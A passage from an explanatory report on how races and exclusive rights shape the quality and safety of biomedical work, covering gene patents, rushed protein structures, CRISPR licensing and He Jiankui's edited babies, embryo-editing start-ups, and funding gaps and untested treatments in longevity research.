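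To deal with this, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Both methods suggest that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research and products.

The most likely explanation for the different results is access to the information. A patent application describes the invention, and the US patent office normally publishes it after 18 months, so scientists could read the gene sequence whether or not the patent was later granted. Many academics also pay little attention to patents. Anyone who wanted Celera's data, however, had to accept its terms. Williams also cites surveys of biomedical researchers suggesting that restricted access to data and materials affects which projects they choose.

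An average can still hide damaging cases. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to keep rival tests off the American market, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA. The average also covers only patents on genes, not patents on tools that many kinds of research need, such as the gene editor CRISPR.

### Rushing the most important proteins

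Genes carry the instructions for proteins, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape, a structural biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and building a more careful model takes longer. Scientists deposit the finished model in the Protein Data Bank, an open archive.

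Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to study what happens when scientists compete to publish first. Their theory is that a scientist chooses how long to work by weighing better quality against the risk of coming second. Leaving aside the cost of delay itself, the credit she can expect is

potential × quality × (chance of coming first × winner's share + chance of coming second × runner-up's share)

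Suppose a project has a potential of 100, and its quality will be 0.8 after six months or 0.9 after a year. A scientist without a rival expects credit of 80 after six months or 90 after a year, so she takes the year. Now suppose she has a rival, and coming second earns 80% of the credit that the same work would earn for coming first. If her chance of coming first is 90% after six months but only 20% after a year, she expects about 78 from finishing in six months and 76 from taking the year, so she rushes. Greater potential would raise both figures by the same proportion, so it makes scientists hurry only because it attracts rivals.

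The 80% is roughly realistic. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, Hill and Stein found that runners-up get 21% fewer citations and are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. This contest is much milder than the winner-takes-all races in some models of AI.

To test the theory, they needed to measure four things for each of 20,434 proteins whose structure nobody had deposited before:

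- **Potential** is the number of citations one would predict from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Hill and Stein express it as a percentile.
- **Rivalry** means that a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.
- **Speed** is the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. It leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals.
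- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein chain. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists cannot inflate them.

Projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to involve a race than projects near the bottom (the 10th), although only about one in ten of the high-potential projects did. Scientists finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the bottom quarter.

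Important proteins might be harder to model. Adjusting for their size and weight reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but proteins can be difficult for other reasons. Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, large publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These scientists have less reason to race, and they write papers about only 19% of their structures, while other scientists do so for 83%.

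As proteins' potential rose, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations among ordinary scientists and 0.26 among the structural genomics groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the two declines should be equal. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of roughly 0.4 to competition. For the least promising proteins, the two groups produced work of about the same quality.

Hausman used the same method for nuclear plants, and it needs a similar assumption here, that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both groups. This may not hold exactly, because the structural genomics groups tend to choose smaller and less studied proteins. These groups may also race a little, in which case 0.4 is too low.

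An experiment supports the explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks, but their score for care was only 3.4% lower. A larger survey of scientists in other fields gave similar results. People might not act as they said they would, but Hill and Stein controlled who faced a rival.

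Structural genomics groups deposited their structures, on average, more than a year sooner after collecting the data than ordinary scientists did, largely because the groups seldom waited to write a paper. Competition for credit made ordinary scientists hurry, but it also gave them a reason to keep a finished structure private until the paper was ready.

### Paying for the work twice

Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original, so the lower part of the range is more believable. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having the first version a few months earlier.

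Structural biologists once had an informal way to limit racing. If a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left that team to work out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein think a similar rule could work where most of the uncertainty comes early. Competing for the first crystal is useful because any one team may fail, but a second team adds little once another has a crystal.

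This form of exclusivity protects careful work, and it differs from Celera's in its timing. The crystallographers had a claim on unfinished work and gave up control when they published. Celera's control began once the data were finished, when other people could start to build on them. Some journals have tried a different remedy, promising to treat papers that come second like those that come first. This makes finishing first less valuable without giving anyone exclusive rights.

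### From poor quality to harm

A blurred protein structure seldom injures anyone, because scientists can check its scores before relying on it, and a drug based on it still has to pass safety tests. By one common standard, about 35% of the ordinary scientists' structures were too blurred for designing drugs, so the main harm to patients is probably delay. Hill and Stein also mention a case more closely related to safety, AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The company mistakenly gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure, and scientists then had less confidence in the results.

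Racing could reduce safety more than it reduces quality. A biologist who does poor work lowers the value of her own paper, whereas a dangerous product may mostly hurt strangers. Later teams can also replace a bad protein structure, but they cannot undo a disaster. On the other hand, the maker of a dangerous product may be fined, while nobody fines a scientist for a blurred structure.

Celera's genes are also only indirect evidence about owning a safety technology. If a company restricted a safety method in the same way, other people would probably improve it less. But a 20% to 30% fall in follow-on research would be an advantage if the research were dangerous. The Bermuda rule suited human genes because publishing them endangered almost nobody. When scientists completed and published the genome of the deadly 1918 influenza virus in 2005, critics objected that this gave away the recipe for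 a weapon.

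## Gene editing: patents, exclusive licences and the first edited babies

Celera sold information about genes, whereas the universities behind CRISPR hold patents on a tool for changing them. The tool can treat a patient or alter an embryo, so choosing who may use it is partly a decision about safety.

CRISPR comes from an immune system that bacteria use against viruses. A short strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell repairs the cut but often makes small mistakes that disable the gene. Scientists can also supply new DNA for the cell to copy into the gap. To target another gene, they only need to change the guide RNA. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, describe the method as cheap, easy and flexible, and say it has worked in every type of organism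 tried so far. The main technical danger is that the enzyme may also cut DNA that resembles the target.

Most gene-editing treatments change body cells, such as those in the blood or liver, so a mistake harms only the patient. An edit to an early embryo can end up in every cell, including future eggs or sperm, so the person's descendants may inherit it. They bear part of the risk but cannot consent to it, which makes embryo editing a clear externality.

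### Who was first

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna of the University of California (UC), Emmanuelle Charpentier, then at Umeå University in Sweden, and their colleagues reported that Cas9 could cut chosen DNA in a test tube. Doudna and Charpentier won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In January 2013 Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, reported editing human and mouse cells. UC and its partners had applied for a patent in May 2012, seven months before the Broad. But according to the Broad Institute's *For journalists* (2025), the Broad paid $70 for a faster examination and received its patent first, in April 2014.

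The dispute concerns eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and include all human, animal and plant cells. Under the American rules of the time, a patent went to whoever invented something first, even if someone else applied earlier. Lawyers divide invention into conception, or having a complete idea, and reduction to practice, or making it work. A team that was second to make an invention work could still win by proving that it had conceived of it first and pursued it diligently.

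In 2022 the US patent office's appeal board decided that the Broad had a working system by 5 October 2012 and that UC's side had not proved an earlier conception. A federal court set this decision aside in May 2025 because the board had relied too heavily on the UC scientists' doubts about their own experiments, and an inventor need not be certain that an idea will work. On 26 March 2026 the board reached the same result, finding that a scientist of ordinary skill could not have made UC's idea work in eukaryotic cells without extensive research (IPWatchdog, *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case*, 2026). UC's side appealed again in May (Tesfaye, *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*).

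Even a final victory would not settle who owns the technology. The law firm WSGR notes that two more claimants, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, have cases on hold until this one ends. The patent office also extends patents to make up for time lost in such disputes, so the eventual winner may get several extra years of exclusivity. In Europe, UC's side was in the stronger position until 2024, when it withdrew two of its main patents before an appeal board could rule on them.

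All this has done little to keep CRISPR from academic scientists. The Broad lets them use its patents for free. According to the Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, the nonprofit Addgene has sent more than 75,000 samples of the Zhang laboratory's materials to over 3,200 institutions. Celera's restrictions, by contrast, had held back later research on the genes it had sequenced.

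### One company for 19,000 genes

The patent holders treated companies differently. UC licensed every use of its patents to Caribou Biosciences, which Doudna had co-founded, and Caribou gave a linked company, Intellia, the exclusive rights to human treatments. The Broad gave the exclusive rights to human treatments to Editas Medicine, which Zhang had co-founded. When the Broad won an early ruling in 2017, Editas's shares rose 29% in a day, according to PBS. Charpentier, who owned a share of the UC side's rights, licensed hers to CRISPR Therapeutics.

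Contreras and Sherkow (2017), in *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery*, call such companies surrogates because they license the technology in the university's place, as well as developing it themselves. Humans have more than 19,000 genes, and no single company can develop treatments for all of them. A surrogate can sublicense what it doesn't use, but the firms that want sublicences are its competitors.

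Sherkow and Contreras (2018), in *Intellectual Property, Surrogate Licensing, and Precision Medicine*, illustrate the loss with a hypothetical case of 100 promising targets and 20 companies that can each handle five. If the university licensed the targets directly to the companies, it could cover all 100. A surrogate keeps five and offers the other 95. If conflicts of interest deter a quarter of the potential licensees, only about 71 of those 95 find a developer, and 24 stay idle.

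Contreras and Sherkow's presentation *Dividing the Spoils of CRISPR* (2017) makes a second, less convincing comparison. It starts with 100 capable firms. Non-exclusive licences lead to 100 treatments, and exclusive licences for single genes or diseases lead to 50. A surrogate works on only five targets, leaves 20 on the "back burner" and sublicenses 25. The figure of 100 treatments is right only if all 100 firms would invest without exclusive rights, which is the point in dispute. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* defends exclusivity as necessary to attract enough investment to make treatments safe and precise. Sherkow and Contreras themselves cite an estimate that late-stage trials can cost $100 million to $700 million per drug. But an exclusive licence for one gene would protect that investment about as well as a licence for all 19,000, so their criticism is much stronger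 against the breadth of these licences than against exclusivity itself.

The Broad's licence to Editas includes an exception to exclusivity, which the Broad calls "inclusive innovation". After an initial period, another company can submit a plan to treat a disease by editing a particular gene. Editas then has a fixed time to say that it is already working on that gene or to commit money to a new programme. If it does neither, the Broad may license the gene to the other company. Sherkow and Contreras object that "active development" is an elastic term and that the licence does not make clear how to settle disputes about it.

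The Broad has licensed its patents more freely for uses other than human treatments, granting over 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014. It also reached an agreement with DuPont Pioneer, an agricultural company that had obtained rights to the UC side's patents through Caribou. According to Seed World, the two offer plant breeders a single licence that covers both sets of patents. A similar pool for everyone else has been under discussion since 2017, but in May 2025 the Broad was still calling on UC to join.

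CRISPR Therapeutics and its partner Vertex, rather than either university's main surrogate, developed the first approved CRISPR medicine. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, and British and American regulators approved it in late 2023. Vertex then agreed to pay Editas $50 million, plus annual fees, for a non-exclusive licence to the Broad's patents. American law generally allows companies to run trials for regulatory approval without infringing patents, so Vertex could wait to get a licence until it had a product to sell. Editas gave up its own sickle cell treatment a year later, after failing to find a partner.

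Other developers moved to newer tools. Base editing changes one DNA letter into another, and prime editing rewrites a short stretch. Neither needs to cut both strands, which avoids some of the worst errors of the original method. But both tools came from another Broad laboratory, and the Broad licensed them to two more companies, Beam Therapeutics and Prime Medicine, under the same model. More firms now hold rights, but each firm's rights still cover a great many diseases.

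The size of the bottleneck is unknown because nobody can count the treatments that companies never started. Judging by Casgevy, the bottleneck does not seem to have stopped a rich rival with its own claim to the technology. A small company without $50 million or a Nobel laureate's patent rights may have found it harder to proceed.

### Using a patent to forbid something

Ownership also allows a patent holder to refuse dangerous uses. The Broad does not license its technology for human germline editing, meaning changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that descendants would inherit. A research licence from Caribou, on the opposite side of the patent dispute, excludes both germline editing and gene drives, which are edits designed to spread through a whole population of animals or plants. *The rise of the ethical license*, by Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, argues that such terms can restrict controversial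 uses while society is still debating them. This is an advantage because a patent holder can change its licence terms much faster than a parliament can usually pass a law. The Broad could not have imposed these terms if it had given CRISPR away.

If an American company with a CRISPR licence edits embryos to start pregnancies, it is acting outside its licence, and the patent holder can sue it for infringement. The patent holder can also sue a company that has no licence. A court may award damages or, more usefully here, order the company to stop. But no inspector enforces patents, so the patent holder has to discover the infringement and be willing to pay for the lawsuit.

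The owner can sue only in countries where it has a patent. A clinic elsewhere can ignore the licence terms, and parents can travel to it. Sherkow, quoted in BioNews' *Human germline genome editing could be curbed by patent law*, concedes that no international agency will stop people from "engaging in genetic medical tourism". Patents normally expire 20 years after the application, so the earliest ones on CRISPR will start to lapse in the early 2030s, whether or not embryo editing is safe by then. The owner could also drop the restriction sooner. Scheinerman and Sherkow warn that such private rules can reverse quickly and that the public has no say in them. The ban will also cover a new editing tool only if that tool's owner chooses to impose it.

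### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born in 2019.

He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit a version of CCR5 with 32 letters missing, and those with two copies of it are highly resistant to the virus. The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not. Clinics can already prevent transmission from the father by washing the sperm, so the girls did not need editing to avoid catching HIV from him.

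The safety work was poor even by He's own evidence. His edits differed from the natural 32-letter deletion, and nobody had tested whether they would protect against HIV or do harm. One twin kept a working copy of the CCR5 gene, so she probably had little protection, yet He's team transferred her embryo. His data also suggested that the embryos were mosaics, with different edits in different cells. The team had checked only a few cells from each embryo, so it could not know what edits all the others carried. The gene also appears to help the body fight some other infections, including West Nile virus.

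He Jiankui had gone on unpaid leave from his university early in 2018. The consent form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had forged the ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. He did not list the trial in a public register until November 2018. A few American scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some had told him they disapproved, but none spoke out publicly.

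In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. A change to Chinese criminal law that took effect in 2021 makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo. He has said that the children are healthy, but their identities are secret, so outsiders cannot check.

Rivalry explains only part of He Jiankui's haste. He cared about being first, telling the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example", and the court found that he had pursued fame and profit. The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed because another team might beat them, but there is no good evidence that anyone else was close to a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The reward for being first can tempt a scientist who has no competitors, and He would have had much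 the same reason to hurry past the checks if nobody else had had access to CRISPR.

He Jiankui also had plenty of warnings. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, examined 61 ethics statements on heritable editing from the preceding three years, and Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003. His secrecy looks more like an attempt to avoid regulators than to avoid rivals. No one had both the power to inspect his work and a duty to report it. The Broad's licence terms did not help, since a patent holder cannot sue over an experiment it does not know about.

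### Companies that want to try again

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a temporary ban on pregnancies with edited embryos. Zhang and Charpentier both signed, though they were on opposite sides of the patent dispute. The group did not seek to restrict laboratory research, and it asked each country to make a public commitment. Many countries have their own bans, but *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* notes that there is still no comprehensive global treaty, only recommendations that depend on national governments to enforce them.

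Several companies entered the field openly in 2025. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the biologist Eriona Hysolli started Manhattan Genomics, which they first called the Manhattan Project. Preventive, led by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, announced in October that it had raised about $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has been more open about wanting to eventually enhance healthy children.

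In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They argued that editing embryos was unsafe and met little medical need. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few would need editing. The founders of Preventive and Manhattan Genomics replied that they wanted to prevent serious disease and would first find out whether editing could be safe. Harrington promised to publish Preventive's results and not to proceed if they showed that editing was too dangerous. Manhattan Genomics planned to work on mice and then monkeys before any human pregnancy.

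By the end of 2025 none of the three had announced a pregnancy, and they had mostly money, staff and plans. Open research like this would be a clear improvement on He Jiankui's, and it could be compatible with a ban that covers only pregnancies. The danger comes later, because investors expect a return, the first company to offer the service would get enormous attention, and a promise to stop is harder to keep once the money has been spent. Since 2015 the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of edited embryos, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. If countries compete to host such companies, a careful company could lose to one that chooses a laxer country, and a moratorium in the United States alone would not prevent that.

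### A treatment for one child

KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets poisonous ammonia build up in the blood. It affects about one baby in 1.3 million, and around half of those with the severe form die in infancy. Doctors and scientists at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a base editor to correct his particular mutation. He received the first dose in February 2025, about six months after they began.

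The team saved time by working on several steps at once and reusing existing parts, while keeping the main safety checks. They tested the treatment in mice and monkeys and searched for off-target edits in human cells. They began with a very low dose and raised it only when KJ tolerated it. Tiny fat particles carry the editor to his liver. As far as anyone can tell, it doesn't alter the cells that will produce his sperm, so he should not pass on any mistake to his children. He could soon eat more protein with less medication, and he went home in June. These early results were good, but they came from one patient with no comparison group, and doctors will have to follow him for years.

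A treatment for one child has no market, so the prospect of monopoly profits could not have funded it. Public grants covered much of the research, and several companies supplied materials or work at their own expense. Both sides of the patent dispute contributed. Base editing came from the Broad, and scientists at a Berkeley institute that Doudna founded helped with the safety testing.

Under the usual rules, a treatment for the next child would count as a new drug and have to repeat most of the tests, even if only the guide had changed. In November 2025 two senior FDA officials described an alternative, the "plausible mechanism" pathway, and the agency published draft guidance in February 2026. Developers have to identify the exact genetic fault, show that the treatment corrects it, and compare the patient's progress with the known course of the disease. If the treatment succeeds in several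 patients in a row, the FDA can approve it for sale and let the developer use the earlier evidence to support versions for other mutations. The developer must keep collecting safety data after approval.

If ten children receive the same delivery particle and editor but different guides, each child adds to the evidence about the shared parts, and only the guide needs entirely new checks. The Philadelphia team has planned a trial on this principle for several related liver disorders, and has published an account of its discussions with the FDA so that others can follow them. However, a rare side effect may not appear in ten children, or even in fifty.

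The FDA's route lets a developer build on its own results but does not require it to share them. If five companies each treat ten children and keep their data private, each company has data on only ten patients. A side effect that strikes one child in 25 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing among ten patients and an 87% chance among all fifty.

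## Longevity research: drugs nobody can own and treatments sold early

Longevity researchers want to slow or reverse the decline that makes heart disease, cancer and dementia more likely with age, instead of treating each disease separately. KJ Muldoon's doctors could see within months that he was eating more protein and needing less medication, but to prove that a drug lengthens life, researchers would have to follow thousands of people until many of them had died. The health news site STAT judged that this would take decades and be astronomically expensive, in a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022).

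Researchers have tried to shorten the wait with ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the levels of proteins in the blood. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial in which six of these clocks gave younger readings for patients given a drug for a lung-scarring disease. But a patient whose lungs improve may have younger-looking blood because she is less ill. Nobody has yet shown that lowering a clock's reading makes people live longer.

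### A cheap drug without an owner

Metformin has treated diabetes for more than 60 years, and any manufacturer may sell it. Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) reports research suggesting that it reduces inflammation and so might protect against several diseases of old age. The evidence in people is mixed. One study found that diabetics taking metformin outlived people without diabetes, but *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls that study flawed. In a trial of 1,874 men with advanced prostate cancer but no diabetes, metformin did not improve survival, according to the website of Peter Attia, MD. Metformin might still help prevent cancer, even if it does not treat it.

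The physician Nir Barzilai proposed a trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), to settle the matter. The six-year trial would enrol more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 American research centres and test whether metformin delays heart disease, cancer and dementia.

Counting several diseases together makes a trial of this size workable. Suppose that each year 1% of participants would develop dementia and 6% would develop any of the diseases or die, and that metformin cuts both rates by a fifth. Among 1,500 people taking it for six years, metformin would prevent about 17 of 88 cases of dementia, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Of the 465 people who would otherwise develop any of the diseases or die in that time, about 82 would not, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

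The FDA accepted the idea in 2015, but the trial has still not begun. MedPath's *Metformin Trial Targeting Aging Awaits Funding Despite Billionaire Interest in Longevity* put the missing sum at $30 million to $50 million and explained that donors preferred "moonshot" projects to an old generic drug. MedPath later gave an estimate of $45 million to $70 million. Barzilai had secured much of the money by 2019 but never raised the rest. AFAR, the charity that manages the project, still appeals for "visionary donors" on its web page *The TAME Trial*. In September 2026, the Israeli journalist וינרב (2026) wrote in *המסע של חוקר הזקנה פרופ' ניר ברזילי לנצח את הביולוגיה של הזמן* that the trial was still waiting for funding.

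No drug company has a good reason to fill the gap. A company that paid for the trial would share any extra sales with every other maker of a very cheap pill. Companies with newer, patented drugs might gain more if a successful trial persuaded the FDA to recognise ageing as something a drug can treat, as AFAR hopes it would. But they would gain just as much if somebody else paid for the trial.

### How long trials use up a patent

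A long trial can leave the owner of a new drug in nearly the same position as a company testing a drug nobody can own. A company normally applies for a patent when it discovers a drug, so the 20 years of protection start running long before the first sale. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*

In prostate cancer, for example, a company paid for a three-year trial in which a drug for advanced disease added 3.9 months of life. The US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early disease, which most men survive for many years.

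If a company applied for a patent just before each trial, it would have 17 years of exclusive sales left after the three-year trial and two after the 18-year trial. American law can restore up to five years of a patent, which would extend the two years to seven. The delay also makes the income less valuable. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a dollar due in three years is worth 75 cents today, and a dollar due in 18 years is worth 18 cents.

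Budish and colleagues compared the number of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. They counted nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which about 70% survive for that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had come back, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

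Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancer might attract less research simply because scientists have fewer good ideas for treating it. They looked at cancers, mainly of the blood, for which companies may use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign of success that replaces survival. Trials of these cancers can be short even when patients live a long time, and the groups with longer survival did not attract less research. Long trials also deterred private funders more than public ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

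They estimate that these delays took about 890,000 years of life from American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that this "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong"; they are responding to their incentives.

Exclusive rights are much easier to justify here than they were for Celera's genes. The public project was going to release those genes within two years, whereas a prevention trial may never happen unless someone can profit from it. A monopoly price keeps some patients from a useful drug for several years, but without a trial, patients would never learn that the drug is useful. Exclusive rights could also bring in far more than a trial costs. If one company controlled metformin as a treatment for ageing and charged 10 million older people $100 a year each, it would take in $1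 billion a year and recover the cost of TAME in under four weeks.

The evidence does not show that longer patents would solve the problem. Budish and colleagues cannot tell how much of the neglect comes from patents and how much from managers who care too little about distant profits. They analyse a reform that would start the patent term at the first sale, but the extra income would come late, when an impatient manager values it least. They also cite earlier studies that found little evidence that stronger patents lead to more research. Cancer researchers at least agree on measuring survival, whereas Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) describes a review that still lists finding the right outcome measures among the tasks ahead for metformin.

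### Other ways to pay

A government can grant exclusivity for the trial data instead of the drug. In the United States, a company that runs essential new trials for a new use of an old drug can get three years in which the FDA will not approve a copy for that use. This would do little for metformin, because doctors could prescribe, and pharmacists dispense, the ordinary diabetes pills for ageing. Data exclusivity works better for drugs that are not yet on the market, including those whose patents would expire during testing. A new chemical drug gets five years of protection, and a biological one gets twelve.

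Prizes avoid the high price, since the winner can collect the money and let everyone make the drug. XPRIZE Healthspan, a competition that began in 2023, offers $101 million, mostly for a treatment that takes no more than a year to make older people's muscles, minds and immune systems work as they did at least ten years earlier. The one-year limit makes the contest manageable, but it favours quick improvements over the slow prevention that TAME would test for. Competitors still need someone to pay for the trials, because a prize comes only after the work is done.

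Public money is the simplest way to fund a metformin trial. At a value of $100,000 per year of life, a $70 million trial would be worth its cost if it led to 700 extra years of life in total among the people who later took the drug. If the chance of success were one in ten, a success would have to yield 7,000 years, or one extra month each for 84,000 people. Tens of millions of people might eventually take it. Companies have not paid for TAME because they would not get exclusive rights, but that does not explain why governments and charities have left it short of money for over a decade.

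### Making old cells younger

Private money has gone instead to treatments that companies can own. The best-funded idea is cellular reprogramming. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes each cell uses. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes could return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, in which it can become any type of cell. He shared a Nobel Prize for this in 2012.

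In partial reprogramming, scientists switch on some of these genes for a limited time. They want an old nerve cell to use its genes as a young one does while remaining a nerve cell. A cell that is reprogrammed too far loses its function and may multiply into a teratoma, a tumour made of jumbled tissues. When scientists in Madrid switched on all four genes throughout the bodies of mice, the animals developed teratomas. Cells also respond at different speeds, so a dose that suits most of them may reprogram a few too far.

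National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the field as a fast-growing and lavishly funded race. These are the main competitors:

| Company | Money and backers | Stated aim or progress |
|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | $3 billion at its launch in 2022, reportedly including money from Jeff Bezos | To reverse disease by restoring the health of cells |
| NewLimit | Co-founded by Brian Armstrong | "Diseases, then longevity" |
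| Retro Biosciences | Sam Altman | Its first drug for human testing helps cells clear waste and does not reprogramme them |
| Life Biosciences | $80 million raised in 2026 | First results in patients, October 2026 |

Armstrong and Altman also back Preventive, the embryo-editing company. Altos's initial funding would have paid for TAME more than forty times.

Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded, was the first to test partial reprogramming in people. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The company left out the fourth, c-Myc, because of its close link to cancer, according to 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026), a Chinese news report. The three genes work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can switch them off. Ledford's *World-first*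 (2026) reports that the approach restored some vision in mice in 2020 and that the company has seen no serious harm in rodents or monkeys.

The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and enclosed, and a patient can survive losing one. Treating the eye also exposes fewer cells to the risk of cancer. If one treated cell in a billion turned cancerous, a treatment that reached a million cells in the eye would cause a tumour in about one patient in a thousand, but a treatment that reached ten billion liver cells would cause about ten tumours per patient. Success in the eye would therefore be weak evidence that whole-body rejuvenation is safe.

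The FDA cleared the trial in January 2026. The first patient, a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, had his injection in April, according to National Geographic. The trial is designed to enroll up to 18 patients, 12 with glaucoma and six with a form of sudden optic nerve damage, according to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). The first three received the lowest dose in one eye and were to take the antibiotic for eight weeks.

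Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the treatment appeared safe in these three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision. An independent safety board then allowed a dose three times as high. The results came after only 56 days, and patients often do better on vision tests with practice. Three patients are too few to reveal any but the most common side effects, and cancer could take years to appear.

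There is no good evidence on whether rivalry has changed any company's safety work. Nobody has compared reprogramming firms that have close rivals with firms that don't, and private companies seldom publish the tests they considered and skipped. Life Biosciences took about six years to go from mouse results to a patient, tested monkeys first, started with a low dose and built in an off switch. That doesn't look rushed, but the FDA would have insisted on much of it anyway. Rivalry may well have helped the field raise money. It could affect safety more later, when a company has to decide how long to watch its first patients before treating a larger organ.

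### Selling first and testing later

Some sellers don't wait for trials. In experiments that joined the blood vessels of old and young mice, some tissues of the old mice recovered. Ambrosia, a Californian company, soon began charging people $8,000 for a litre of plasma, the liquid part of blood, from young donors. It called this a clinical trial, but the participants paid to take part and none received a placebo. In February 2019 the FDA warned that young plasma had no proven benefit against ageing and could cause allergic reactions, lung injury and dangerous strain on the circulation. Ambrosia stopped the treatments the same day, but its founder was selling plasma again by the end of the year.

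Other companies have moved outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Próspera, a special economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose another country's regulations or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has sold a gene therapy there for about $25,000. The therapy gives cells instructions for making follistatin, a protein that increases muscle growth. Minicircle has promoted it as a treatment for ageing without first testing it in a large controlled trial.

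People who buy untested longevity treatments bear most of the risk themselves, but they cannot feel whether they are ageing more slowly and are unlikely to hear of rare or delayed injuries. A seller who already has customers would gain little from a proper trial, which costs money and might show that the product doesn't work. Some of these treatments are far riskier than metformin, which has six decades of safety records but which researchers cannot raise the money to test as a longevity drug.

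Some American states are making such sales easier at home. Federal law lets people with life-threatening illnesses try drugs that have passed only the first phase of human testing. Montana extended this to all patients in 2023, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that offer such drugs. A 2025 Florida law lets doctors treat pain, wounds and orthopaedic problems with some stem-cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. Supporters argue that adults should be free to take informed risks, and that the normal route is too slow for people who are already old. But little is known about a drug at this stage, because first-phase trials are small and mainly look for short-term harm. If ER-100 injured one patient in 20, its 18-person trial would still have a 40% chance of showing no injuries.

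A clinic in Montana still needs a manufacturer willing to supply the drug. Life Biosciences could refuse to let anyone sell ER-100 early, much as the Broad Institute refuses to license its technology for embryo editing, but nobody has similar control over plasma.

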